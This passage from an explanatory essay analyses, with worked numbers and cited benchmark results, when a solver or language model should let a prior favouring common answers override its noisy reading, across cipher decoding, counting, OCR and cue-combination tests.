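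| 2 | 80.0% | 92.8% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 94.4% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 96.8% | 73.7% |

A majority vote among three readings still does slightly worse than always giving the common answer. The solver with a prior gives the rare answer only when all its readings agree on it, which is less likely with three readings than with two. A third reading therefore makes the solver do worse on the rare answer, but it gains more on the common answer than it loses.

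These figures depend on the readings being independent. If the second reading just copies the first in half of cases, the rare answer has a probability of only 40% even when both readings indicate it, and the solver should override them. In this example, two readings that agree on the rare answer are enough to accept it only if the second copies the first less than about 22% of the time.

Running a language model again at temperature zero almost always gives the same answer. A more independent reading would require a different method, such as a short program that does the counting, or possibly a count recovered from the network's internal activations. If the program hardly ever makes mistakes, its result can replace the model's original answer, and the prior matters very little.

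### When some mistakes cost more

All these thresholds are for average accuracy, which counts every question equally. Someone who uses a cipher to send unusual messages may care more about the unusual words. If a mistake on the rare answer is w times as bad as one on the common answer, R/w replaces R in the formulas.

If w is 10 in the two-answer example, the break-even error rate rises from 10% to 53%, so a solver with a 20% error rate should follow its signal. In 1,000 questions, it would make 20 mistakes on the rare answer and 180 on the common one, for a total loss of 380. Overriding the signal would produce 100 mistakes on the rare answer and none on the common one, for a total loss of 1,000.

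Some tests measure accuracy separately for rare and common answers and then average the two. This gives both groups equal weight, however many questions each has, and raises the error-rate threshold in the example to 50%. With a 20% error rate, trusting the signal scores 80%, while always overriding it scores 100% on common answers and zero on rare ones, for an average of 50%.

### Reporting probabilities instead of one answer

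A solver may also report how probable each answer is. A common way to score such reports is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the solver gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and infinite if it is 0. A solver that gives each of its results a probability of 1 will therefore get an infinite loss the first time it is wrong.

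Consider all the questions on which the signal indicates the rare answer, and suppose that it is correct on a share p of them. If the solver reports a probability of x for the rare answer each time, its average loss is

−p ln(x) − (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is lowest when x equals p. When the prior matches the task distribution, p is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, with odds of

p / (1 − p) = (1 − e) / e × P(rare) / P(common)

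A solver that ignored the prior would leave out the last fraction and report odds of (1 − e)/e. Unless the two answers are equally common, the two reports differ at every error rate between zero and 100%, so the solver that uses the prior has the lower average loss at all of these rates and there is no break-even rate. If the solver never makes mistakes, the two reports are the same.

Choosing a single answer is different because it depends only on which answer is most probable. In the two-answer example with a 5% error rate, a solver that sees a rare signal gives the rare answer a probability of 68% if it uses the prior and 95% if it ignores it. The rare answer is more probable either way, so the prior doesn't change the solver's choice. But reporting 95% is overconfident, and log loss penalises it heavily on the 32% of rare signals that are wrong.

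These are the average results for that example at several error rates. The solver that ignores the prior gives the indicated answer a probability of 1 − e.

| Error rate | Accuracy without the prior | Accuracy with the prior | Log loss without the prior | Log loss with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.199 | 0.119 |
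| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.179 |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.500 | 0.252 |

The prior does not change accuracy until the error rate passes 10%, but at an error rate of 5% it already reduces the log loss by 40%.

The signal also helps a solver report probabilities when it no longer affects the chosen answer. At an error rate of 20%, the best single answer is always the common one. A solver that reports 90% for that answer on every question has an average loss of 0.325. A solver that uses the signal can report 97% when the signal indicates the common answer and 69% when it doesn't, which lowers the loss to 0.252.

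Developers train language models on next-word prediction with log loss, which encourages a model to use a prior on any task where it sometimes makes mistakes, even if the mistakes are too rare to justify overriding its signal. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on how the model picks an answer from its probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are exactly right and each answer is a single token. At temperature zero, the model overrides its signal only when doing so improves accuracy. At temperature one, it samples from the probabilities. With an error rate of 5%, it would then give the common answer after 32% of rare signals, and its accuracy would be 93% instead of 95%. With an error rate of 20%, its accuracy would be 85% instead of 90%, because it would sometimes give the rare answer when the common one was more likely to be correct.

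## Whether the prior fits the questions being asked

The break-even error rates in the last section assume that an answer with a prior of 90% is correct on 90% of the questions. But a solver's score depends on how often each answer is correct, which may differ from the prior it used to choose.

Take the two-answer example again, with an error rate of 20% and a solver that expects the common answer 90% of the time. This solver gives the common answer to every question, so its accuracy is simply the common answer's share of the questions. A solver that trusts its signal has an accuracy of 1 − e whatever that share is. Always giving the common answer is therefore better only if

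share of the common answer > 1 − e

which here means more than 80%:

| Common answer's share of the questions | Accuracy if the solver always gives it | Accuracy if the solver trusts its signal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

On a test with equal numbers of both answers, using the prior lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%. The solver reasons the same way in every row, and only the questions differ.

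A prior can be somewhat wrong without lowering accuracy. If the true share is 85%, a solver that expects 90% is still right to override its signal. A wrong prior does more harm to the reported probabilities. On the test with equal numbers of both answers, the solver that expects 90% has an average log loss of 0.88, compared with 0.50 for one that ignores the prior. Reporting 50% every time without reading the questions would give a lower loss than 0.88, at 0.69.

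### Tests made of rare answers

When the usual answer is correct, a model that counts and a model that only recalls the usual answer give the same reply. To tell them apart, researchers need questions where the usual answer is wrong.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with three legs, an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe and a chessboard with a piece missing. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

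*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of 16 newer models, using 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an ordinary picture and one altered to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual count and 11.4% were some other wrong number.

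The models' overall accuracy depends on what share of the pictures are altered. When half are altered, it is about 71%. If one picture in 1,000 were altered, it would be 91.6%, the same as on ordinary pictures alone.

Whether the prior helps could depend on the mix of ordinary and altered pictures. For a rough estimate, suppose that without a prior the models would be right on 81% of all pictures, which is how often they were right on altered pictures when they didn't give the usual count. Dropping the prior would then raise accuracy by about 11 points on an equal mix and lower it by about 10 points on ordinary pictures alone. Keeping and dropping the prior would be equally accurate if about three quarters of the pictures were ordinary. The 81% is probably too high, since the models may have departed from the usual count mainly where the change was easy to see.

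Some of the errors may not come from a prior. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of those with one added. A prior that fitted the world would make them miss an added leg on a dog more often than a missing one, because three-legged dogs are far more common than five-legged ones. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook, which would be a difference in likelihood.

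Ciphers raise the same issue. McCoy and colleagues point out that the standard way to test decoding would be to encrypt many sentences from ordinary text, but that this would miss the effect of probability because improbable sentences are rare in such text. In their tests, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones. If one sentence in 100 were scrambled, its average would be 50.6%, too close to 51% to reveal the problem. If half were scrambled, the average would be 32%.

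Critics of a model's reliance on probability cite its accuracy on rare answers, or an average that weights rare and common answers equally, while defenders cite its average accuracy over ordinary text. Both sets of figures can be correct for the same model, and choosing between them requires knowing what people will ask the model to do.

Web frequencies help to explain GPT-4's errors in the counting experiment, but they can't justify them. McCoy and colleagues used the same number of lists of each length, so 30 was correct no more often than 29. A solver whose miscounts are always off by one, equally often in either direction, would therefore gain by changing 29 to 30 only if it miscounted more than 67% of the time. If list lengths had followed the web frequencies, that threshold would have been 50% or less.

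### One question and the average

Someone who asks a question wants the right answer to that question, and may not care about average accuracy. But a probability for a single question has to come from some group of similar questions, and every question belongs to many such groups. The sentence about chanted names is both a rot-13 message and an item in McCoy and colleagues' test with altered sentences. Among rot-13 messages in general, "changed" is much more likely to be correct than "chanted", but in that test it was never correct. A solver told how the researchers had made the sentences should have written "chanted" even if its own decoding gave "changed".

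The solver should base its prior on the narrowest group of questions that it can recognise and knows something about. Nothing in the encrypted sentence showed that a researcher had altered it, so a solver could reason well and still give the wrong answer.

A solver can use a run of questions to judge whether its prior fits them. Suppose a solver with a 20% error rate thinks there is a 90% chance that it is getting ordinary questions, on which the common answer is right 90% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is getting a test on which each answer is right half the time. At first it should give the common answer even when its signal points to the rare one, because the common answer's expected share is 86%, which is higher than the solver's 80% accuracy. Signals point to the rare answer on 26% of ordinary questions and 50% of test questions. If five of the first ten signals do so, the chance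 that this is the test rises to 29%. The common answer's expected share then falls to 78%, and the solver should start trusting its signals.

The readers in Gibson and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they took a writer's sentences more literally if the writer seemed prone to saying odd things. A model that gets each question in a separate conversation can't learn this way.

An average error rate can also hide which people the mistakes affect. Many men in Colombia spell their first name "Jhon", which in most English text is a misspelling of "John". A model that transcribes handwritten forms from around the world might make fewer mistakes overall by always writing "John", but it would get every Jhon's name wrong. If the form also has a Colombian address on it, the model can use a prior that fits Colombian names and do better for both Johns and Jhons.

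### Answers to this kind of request

The prior that a solver needs is therefore narrower than a ranking of how common strings are in general. Write r for the request apart from the particular input, which includes the instructions, any worked examples and whatever the solver knows about the person asking. The posterior is then

P(y | s, r) ∝ P(s | y, r) × P(y | r)

P(y | r) can differ greatly from how common y is as text. English sentences are far more common online than rot-13 strings, but when someone asks for a sentence in rot-13, an English answer has almost no chance of being right. Web pages use the number 30 in prices, dates and ages as well as in counts, so how often 30 appears online may not match how often people ask a model to count a list of 30 items.

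The fact that someone asks a question can also be evidence about the answer. People seldom photograph a shoe and ask how many stripes it has, and someone who does may suspect a counterfeit. If so, four stripes would be more common on the shoes people ask about than on shoes in general. Vo and colleagues found that adding the subject's name to their altered pictures, such as "Adidas" on the logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by another two to six points. That name is good evidence for three stripes on most shoes, but much weaker evidence on a suspected counterfeit.

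GPT-4 sometimes based the content of its answer on the wrong part of a request. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode messages enciphered with a shift of two, it often wrote about ciphers when the messages were about something else. It decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". In other messages, it replaced a city council with a code breaker, and the definition of a donor with the decryption of a cipher.

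A preference for common text can't explain these errors because, as McCoy and colleagues note, "decryption" is much less common than "decision". They attribute the errors to the prompt, which contained words such as "cipher" and "decode" and so made related words more probable. Predicting related words would be sound in most documents, since a page that mentions ciphers is likely to mention them again. But these messages were sentences from a news site, and the instructions for decoding them gave no information about their topics. A solver should use the instructions to infer that the answer is an English sentence, but not to guess its topic.

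Suppose "decision" is 100 times as common as "decryption" in general, but "decryption" is ten times as common as "decision" in text about ciphers. A solver that takes its prior from text about ciphers changes the odds by a factor of 1,000 without any evidence about the message. A reliable signal from the cipher could still outweigh this change. GPT-4 decoded only 2% of sentences with this cipher's shift, so its signal was weak. It evidently got something from the cipher, though, because "decryption" and "decision" begin with the same three letters.

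### What models' priors look like

Researchers can infer a model's prior from its answers when the input favours no particular answer, though they can't read the prior off the model's parameters. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models from Google and Meta a string of letters and asked which shift of the alphabet, from 0 to 25 places, had produced it. The strings were random, so there was no reason to prefer any shift.

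The models preferred some shifts anyway. Gemma 3 4B concentrated its probability on one shift, which may reflect the shift of three that Julius Caesar used. The smaller Gemma model also favoured low shifts, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more evenly, with more of it on high shifts.

The method models the log probabilities on each prompt as the sum of a fixed preference, the evidence in the prompt and some noise, then estimates the preference. With random strings, the evidence is the same for every shift, so the estimate is close to a plain average over the 200 prompts. Cheng and colleagues describe the resulting prior as a summary of the model's behaviour, "not meant to represent an explicit internal object".

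People use some shifts far more than others, so an uneven prior over shifts isn't in itself a defect. It would fit poorly if it peaked away from the common shifts of one, three and thirteen. The experiment also has limited bearing on decoding, since the models only had to name a shift. That measures a prior over keys, while the errors on rare sentences depend on a prior over messages. Because the answers were numbers, a model biased towards the number 3 in every setting would give the same result as one whose prior favours Caesar's cipher.

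Preferences among numbers can depend heavily on the request. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random integer within a range and computed the probability of each possible reply. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made the probabilities less even in all 15 models studied. Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30. Afterwards, it gave almost all of it to 17. Other models favored other numbers after tuning, and Qwen3-1.7B's preference changed from 17 to 15.

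The models gave multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict before tuning, and almost never afterwards. But when GPT-4 counted letters, it did best on round numbers and answered "30" for a list of 29. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that a model doesn't use the same prior over numbers for every task. Estimating a model's prior from web text, as McCoy and colleagues did by counting how often each number occurs, also calls for caution, because tuning can change the prior learned from the web. Ansari found that the favourite number before tuning didn't predict the favourite afterwards.

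These preferences cause no errors when a model picks a random number, since no pick is right or wrong, but they do cause errors in video counting. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 complete repetitions and asked models how many there were. Their detailed analysis used equal numbers of clips for each count, so every number was correct 5% of the time. But 10 made up 13.7% of the answers and 12 made up 7.6%. The models tended to give a number more often when its word was more common in text, with a correlation of 0.41.

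A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation, so word frequency is at best part of the explanation. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the probabilities of the words from "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL favoured "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 favoured "eighteen", which are not especially common words. Exercise programmes often prescribe sets of 10, 12 or 15, and the models may have learned this too. If so, their prior could work well on videos of people finishing a set but badly on clips that researchers have cut to cover every count from 1 to 20 repetitions.

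The same models behaved differently on four-second animations in which, for example, a disc flashed between 1 and 20 times. Qwen3-VL's average error was 1.50 for counts up to 6, 6.99 for counts from 7 to 13 and 13.91 for higher counts. Answering "3" every time would give average errors of 1.5, 7 and 14. The model seems to have given small numbers almost regardless of the count, although it may also have answered low because it missed some flashes. If a prior is responsible, that prior changes with the kind of video.

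### An instruction to be exact

A user who knows that a model favours common answers might tell it to be exact. Whether the model should then change how much weight it gives the prior depends on what it can learn from the instruction.

A request simply to be accurate should not change how much weight the prior gets, because the answer most likely to be correct already takes the prior into account. At most, the request might justify more effort, such as a second reading.

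A warning that the answers may be unusual is different, because it is evidence about the task distribution. Suppose a decoder reads "owl" but normally expects "own" 10,000 times as often, and a warning reduces this to ten times as often. The break-even error rate for a single misread letter rises from 0.25% to 71%, so any reasonably competent decoder should now keep "owl". A user who says that mistakes on unusual words matter most also raises the break-even rate, but by changing how much each mistake matters.

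Sometimes a user wants the solver's own reading of the input rather than its best guess. Suppose the user already knows that the common answer is right 90% of the time, and the solver has an error rate of 20%. If the solver reports its signal and that signal is the rare answer, the user's probability for that answer rises from 10% to 31%. If the solver applies the prior first, it reports the common answer every time, so the user learns nothing. A laboratory technician likewise records the value the instrument shows and leaves the doctor to judge whether it is plausible for this patient. A user may therefore have good reason to tell a solver to report only what it finds in the input, even if this makes its answers less accurate.

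Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures were altered, so counts might be unrealistic, and asked them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8 points, to about 34%. The instruction made little difference on ordinary pictures. People scored about 98% on the altered pictures with or without the instruction.

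This change is small for a solver that believed the warning. The prior probability of a four-eared rabbit might be one in a million for an ordinary photograph and perhaps one in ten after such a warning, which raises the odds by a factor of about 100,000. If a prior over counts caused the models' mistakes, the models adjusted it far too little.

Even the small improvement may not mean that the models adjusted a prior, because an instruction can affect a model without giving it any information. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 calculated a linear function more accurately when the prompt began with the obvious instruction that it must return an answer based on an input.

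McCoy and colleagues expect people to be better than language models at setting probability aside in deterministic tasks. They didn't test this, and they think people would probably also decode "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

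## Whether models lean on the prior as much as their errors warrant

A solver may favour common answers because its signal is unreliable, or because training has left it with a habit of producing common text. A solver with a pure habit might write the most common answer it can think of on one question in ten, whatever its signal indicates, and it would go on doing so even if its computation became perfect. A solver that uses its prior rationally would behave differently:

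- Its preference for common answers would be stronger on tasks where its signal is wrong more often.
- The preference would disappear on tasks where its signal is never wrong.
- Its wrong answers would be common ones that are easy to confuse with the correct one, and would stray further only when the signal carried very little information.

A solver that misjudges its own error rate could also show all of these patterns. So they can be evidence that a model uses a prior in the right direction, but not that it relies on the prior the right amount.

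### Wrong answers that resemble the right one

In their rot-13 test with altered sentences, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to restore the usual wording. Because a model could also make errors elsewhere in a sentence, they scored the altered word separately and got the same result. GPT-4 changed "otters" to "others" in "collaborate with otters", and "monument" to "moment" in "even for a monument".

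For ordinary messages, changes like these were probably warranted. When GPT-4 decoded unaltered news sentences in rot-13, its answers were on average 3.4 letter edits away from the correct ones, or about 5% of the letters in a 70-letter sentence. This error rate is far above the break-even rate of 0.25% calculated earlier for "owl" and "own", so a decoder this unreliable should prefer the usual sentence. The estimate is rough because it counts mistakes in the final answers, where the prior may already have corrected some decoding errors and introduced others.

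In other cases GPT-4 seems to have used its prior too little. When asked to join the first letters of seven words that spell "UNCLEAR", it answered "UNCLERA". Acronyms don't have to be words, but "UNCLEAR" is vastly more common and only swaps the last two letters, so a solver that got "UNCLERA" should have suspected a mistake. A habit of producing common text doesn't explain this error either.

Models that read text from images make similar mistakes. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Given random letters, it produced no real words, though it turned "qUtjpy" into the more pronounceable "u'qtippy". The paper describes this as the model struggling without its priors. As in Lee and colleagues' test with random letters, no common word was similar enough to the input for the model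 to produce it instead.

### Wrong answers with little connection to the input

With a shift of ten, GPT-4's answers were on average 68.4 edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Besides the line from Hamlet, it returned "We are what we repeatedly do", a saying often attributed to Aristotle, and a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox. The correct answers were the same ordinary news sentences for both ciphers, so oddness in those sentences can't explain the difference. A fixed habit of quoting can't explain it either, because it would have appeared with rot-13 too.

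A rational solver's answers would drift in the same direction, but this drift sometimes went too far. The cipher leaves spaces in place, so the length of every word is visible. The sentence that GPT-4 replaced with a line from Hamlet begins "As a doctor of humanities". Its second word has one letter, so a solver that can count letters could rule out "To be or not to be". In another of McCoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so it could usually work out the letters in its tokens, although enciphered words may be harder.

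Other answers did match the word lengths at first. With a shift of twelve, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, and "not" is correct.

*CipherBank* (2025) reports that when chat models fail to decode a message, they tend to write something coherent whose structure doesn't match the original, while reasoning models, trained to work through long chains of thought, keep more of the original's pattern. A better signal in the reasoning models could explain this, though the two types also differ in their training.

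### How the effect changes with the error rate

When there are more than two possible answers, a perfectly rational solver's gap between common and rare answers can widen and then close again as it makes more mistakes. Checking whether a model's gap widens with its errors is therefore an unreliable test of the rational account.

Take a task with three possible answers. A quotation is correct on 90% of the questions, an ordinary sentence on 9% and an odd sentence on 1%. When the signal is wrong, it is equally likely to indicate either of the other two. By the earlier formula, the solver should replace the odd sentence with the quotation once its error rate passes 2.2%, and replace the ordinary sentence once it passes 16.7%:

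| Error rate | Accuracy on the ordinary sentence | Accuracy on the odd sentence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

At the highest error rate, the ordinary sentence, too, is less probable than the quotation. GPT-4's results on rare shifts resemble this row, since it decoded almost none of the news sentences.

Comparing two models by their gaps can therefore mislead. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues found that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. GPT-4 had scored 51% and 13%. o1 made far fewer mistakes, but its gap was 45 points instead of 38. This could come from a fixed habit, or from a rational solver that had moved from the bottom row of the table towards the middle.

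Comparing o1's performance on two ciphers is more informative. It did about equally well with shifts of twelve and thirteen on the most probable sentences, but worse with a shift of twelve, which is much rarer online, on less probable ones. The probability of the answer thus mattered more on the cipher that o1 had presumably learned less well, as the rational account predicts. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, because scores above 90% leave little room for a difference.

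The acronym test supports the same conclusion. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76% on common answers to 67% on rare ones, while GPT-3.5, which made more mistakes, fell from 39% to 18%. McCoy and colleagues drew all the input words from the same high-probability group, so easier inputs can't explain either drop.

Models made some mistakes in all of these tests. They came closest to making none in the number version of the cipher in the 2024 chain-of-thought study, where GPT-4 was almost always right, but that version also removed the difference between common and rare answers.

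### Longer reasoning before improbable answers

OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports how many tokens it contains. On all four tasks that McCoy and colleagues used to test output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. Token counts can also reveal differences in difficulty that don't show up in accuracy. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

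A rational solver would also work longer on improbable answers. Suppose it gets 20% of readings wrong, so each reading multiplies the odds of the answer it indicates by four, and it stops once the odds reach 99 to 1. If the common answer starts at 9 to 1 in favour, two agreeing readings raise the odds to 144 to 1, which is enough. The rare answer starts at 9 to 1 against and needs five. The solver then gets nearly every question right, and its prior mainly affects how many readings it takes.

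However, reasoning models write more on many kinds of hard problems. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models to find which two variables determined an outcome. The models wrote more when there were more variables to consider, and still more when the outcome depended on whether the two variables had the same value. None of the possible answers was a more common piece of text than the others, as a news sentence can be, so extra tokens alone don't show that a prior is involved.

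Visible chains of thought give a better idea of what models use the extra tokens for. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave models ciphers that decode to nonsense words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 repeatedly flagged its result as doubtful because it made no sense in English, but eventually gave the right answer to the one decoding question they tried. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, did this so often that it ran out of tokens before answering, and it scored zero. Checking an implausible result is sensible, but each check that gives the same nonsense word makes a slip less likely, and at some point the solver should accept the word.

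McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways o1 could favour common answers. The bias may enter as the model generates each word, or when it compares several lines of reasoning and selects the one with the most plausible conclusion. The second would be closer to weighing a prior against evidence.

### Practice as a rival explanation

Models might do better on common answers simply because they were trained more on those strings. If so, common inputs should help them too, which an output prior doesn't predict.

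McCoy and colleagues found a significant effect in every test of output probability. Input probability mattered less consistently. It significantly affected GPT-4's performance at encoding into rot-13, but not at reversing sentences, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. In counting, the effects were mostly small, and some were the opposite of what was expected. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although letters are far more common.

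Input probability had a large effect only on the birthday task, where the model has to recall the answer. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least frequently mentioned. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that when input probability matters in other tasks, the model is also relying partly on memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

The encoding results fit this conjecture. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences, 10% of the medium ones and 11% of the low ones. The medium and low sets contain the same words in a different order, so a model that had memorised the cipher forms of individual words would do about equally well on both. In decoding, accuracy fell further from the medium set to the low set, which a prior over sentences can explain but practice with individual words can't.

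Later results give practice a larger role. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to encode and decode 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words at several shifts, with these accuracies:

| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
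| Encoding | Nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

In decoding, the accuracy gap between English and nonsense shrinks from 72 to 36 points as GPT-4o makes more mistakes on English, whereas the simple prediction is that it would grow. The fact that a gap can close again at high error rates doesn't explain this well, because English accuracy was still 68%. With 25 texts in each condition, the narrowing is close to what chance could produce.

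Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look at a shift of three. The encoding scores support this. GPT-4o scored 64% on English words and 4% on nonsense, though an output prior can hardly help with encoding. Memorised pairs could account for much of the decoding gap at that shift too. But the tasks weren't quite alike, because GPT-4o wrote out its letter substitutions only when decoding.

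The scores for individual letters are harder to explain by memorised words. Averaged over four shifts, with encoding and decoding combined, GPT-4o got the first letter right in 91.5% of English texts and 95.5% of nonsense texts. For the third letter, the figures were 84% and 72%. A memorised word should help from its first letter onwards. A prior helps little with the first letter, since many letters can begin a word, but helps more as the earlier letters narrow the possibilities.

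Counting accuracy also depends on things that neither probability easily explains. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) tested how well models count the items in lists where the items are clearly separated and none repeat. Accuracy varied with the kind of item, and controls ruled out differences in tokenization as the cause. The correct number doesn't depend on the kind of item, so an output prior over numbers can't fully explain counting errors.

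### Weighing evidence by its reliability

The cipher tests show that common answers have an advantage, but they don't measure how much weight a model gives its prior. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tried to measure that weight in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. Their benchmark, BayesBench, borrows methods from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities.

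Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. They received each problem as text, as an image or as both. In a fourth task, they estimated how long a conversation had lasted from its transcript. The input determines the answers to the line and path problems, but a transcript leaves some doubt about how fast the speakers talked. Ma and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could.

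People's estimates in such tasks drift towards the middle of the range they have been seeing, and so did some of the models'. Ma and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

estimate = (1 − w) × measurement + w × prior mean

Here w is the weight of the prior, between 0 and 1. If the true values vary around the prior mean with a standard deviation of τ, and the solver's measurements miss by a standard deviation of σ, the best weight is

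w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

This adapts the break-even calculation to continuous quantities. The weight on the prior, w, is zero when measurements are perfect and rises towards 1 as they get worse. For example, w should be 0.2 when τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, and should rise to 0.5 if a blurred image doubles σ to 0.2.

Ma and colleagues changed the conditions in five ways that should increase w. They blurred the images by a constant amount, blurred them by an increasing amount, showed the model more of its earlier trials, told it the range of recent values, or told it that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. Their consistency score adds a point each time w rises or stays the same and subtracts one each time it falls. A model gets no point if w is above 0.9, because it then barely uses the stimulus. With five changes on three tasks, the score runs from −15 to 15.

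More accurate models generally had higher scores, so their behaviour tended to shift in the right direction. But the score ignores the size of the shift. In the example above, a model that moved from 0.2 to 0.21 would gain the same point as one that moved to 0.5. A model whose weights changed at random would also score up to about 8 fairly often, because the sum of 15 random steps of +1 or −1 has a standard deviation of nearly 4. Ma and colleagues count only the direction because the right size depends on how well each model perceives the stimulus, but measuring each model's σ would give the right size too.

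Another part of the benchmark does compare amounts. When a model gets text and an image together, the best simple combination weights each source by one over its error variance. Suppose estimates from text miss by 1 unit on average and estimates from images by 3. The text should then get 90% of the weight, which gives a combined error of about 0.95. Equal weights would give an error of about 1.6, worse than using the text alone.

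GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the path problems when they came as text and much less accurate when they came as images, but it gave the images too much weight when it had both. By contrast, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its separate estimates, apparently by combining them in a more complicated way. GPT-5 Mini was still among the most accurate models overall, so high accuracy on a deterministic task doesn't show that a model gives its prior the right weight.

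If models' probabilities were well-weighted posteriors over answers, choosing a more probable answer to a question would usually improve accuracy. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this on models from three families with up to 8 billion parameters, using eight methods of choosing text from a model's predictions. Across questions, more probable responses were more often correct, especially in mathematics. But among responses to the same question, probability had no consistent relationship with correctness, and methods that produced more probable text didn't reliably produce more correct answers.

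This is weaker evidence against rational weighting than it may seem, because the probabilities are for whole responses, including reasoning and wording. A model can express one answer in many ways, so the correct answer could have the highest total probability even if the single most probable response is wrong.

### People reading words and estimating dots

Psychologists had applied the same reasoning to people well before language models. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, even in clear print. Some theories treated this as a by-product of how the mind stores words, for example in a list that it searches in order of frequency. In *The Bayesian Reader* (2006), Dennis Norris argued that an ideal reader with imperfect perception would also recognise common words faster. If perception were perfect and instant, knowing that one word is more common than another would not help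 to identify it.

In Norris's model, the reader collects noisy samples of the printed word until one candidate is probable enough. A common word starts with a higher prior and so needs fewer samples, as with the repeated readings above. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the word's rarity, which matches how people's recognition times change with frequency. So a prior can affect how long people take even when they make almost no mistakes. o1 uses extra tokens when the answer is improbable, which looks similar, although nobody has shown that those tokens work as repeated samples.

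Estimating dots is closer to the counting tasks, since the picture fixes the number. People who glance at up to about four dots are almost always right, and their errors grow steadily for larger sets. In *A unified account of numerosity perception*, Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020) derived both patterns from a model with a single mental system, though many researchers had attributed them to two separate ones. The system can take in only a limited amount of information and has to represent small numbers more often than large ones. In four experiments with 100 people each, Cheyette and Piantadosi varied the amount of information available, and people's estimates closely followed the model's predictions.

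In this account, the prior determines which numbers the system represents precisely, as well as which answer it chooses at the end. A language model that did the same could count lists of 30 more accurately than lists of 29 because it distinguished 30 better from other numbers, not because it guessed 30 more often. GPT-4's answer of "30" to a list of 29 suggests that it guesses 30 more often.

### Whether any behaviour could count against the account

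Critics of Bayesian psychology object that a researcher can nearly always find a prior and a likelihood that make a behaviour look rational. Jones and Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), complained that many Bayesian models are not tied to measurements of the environment or to the mechanisms of the mind. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argued that researchers often adjust these models after seeing the data, and that simpler non-Bayesian models frequently fit the data just as well.

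In the earlier two-answer task, where the break-even error rate is 10%, a researcher can call a solver rational whether it overrides its rare signals or trusts them. The researcher can assume an error rate of 15% if the solver overrides them, or 5% if it trusts them. Only a separate measurement of the error rate can show whether the solver's choice was a mistake.

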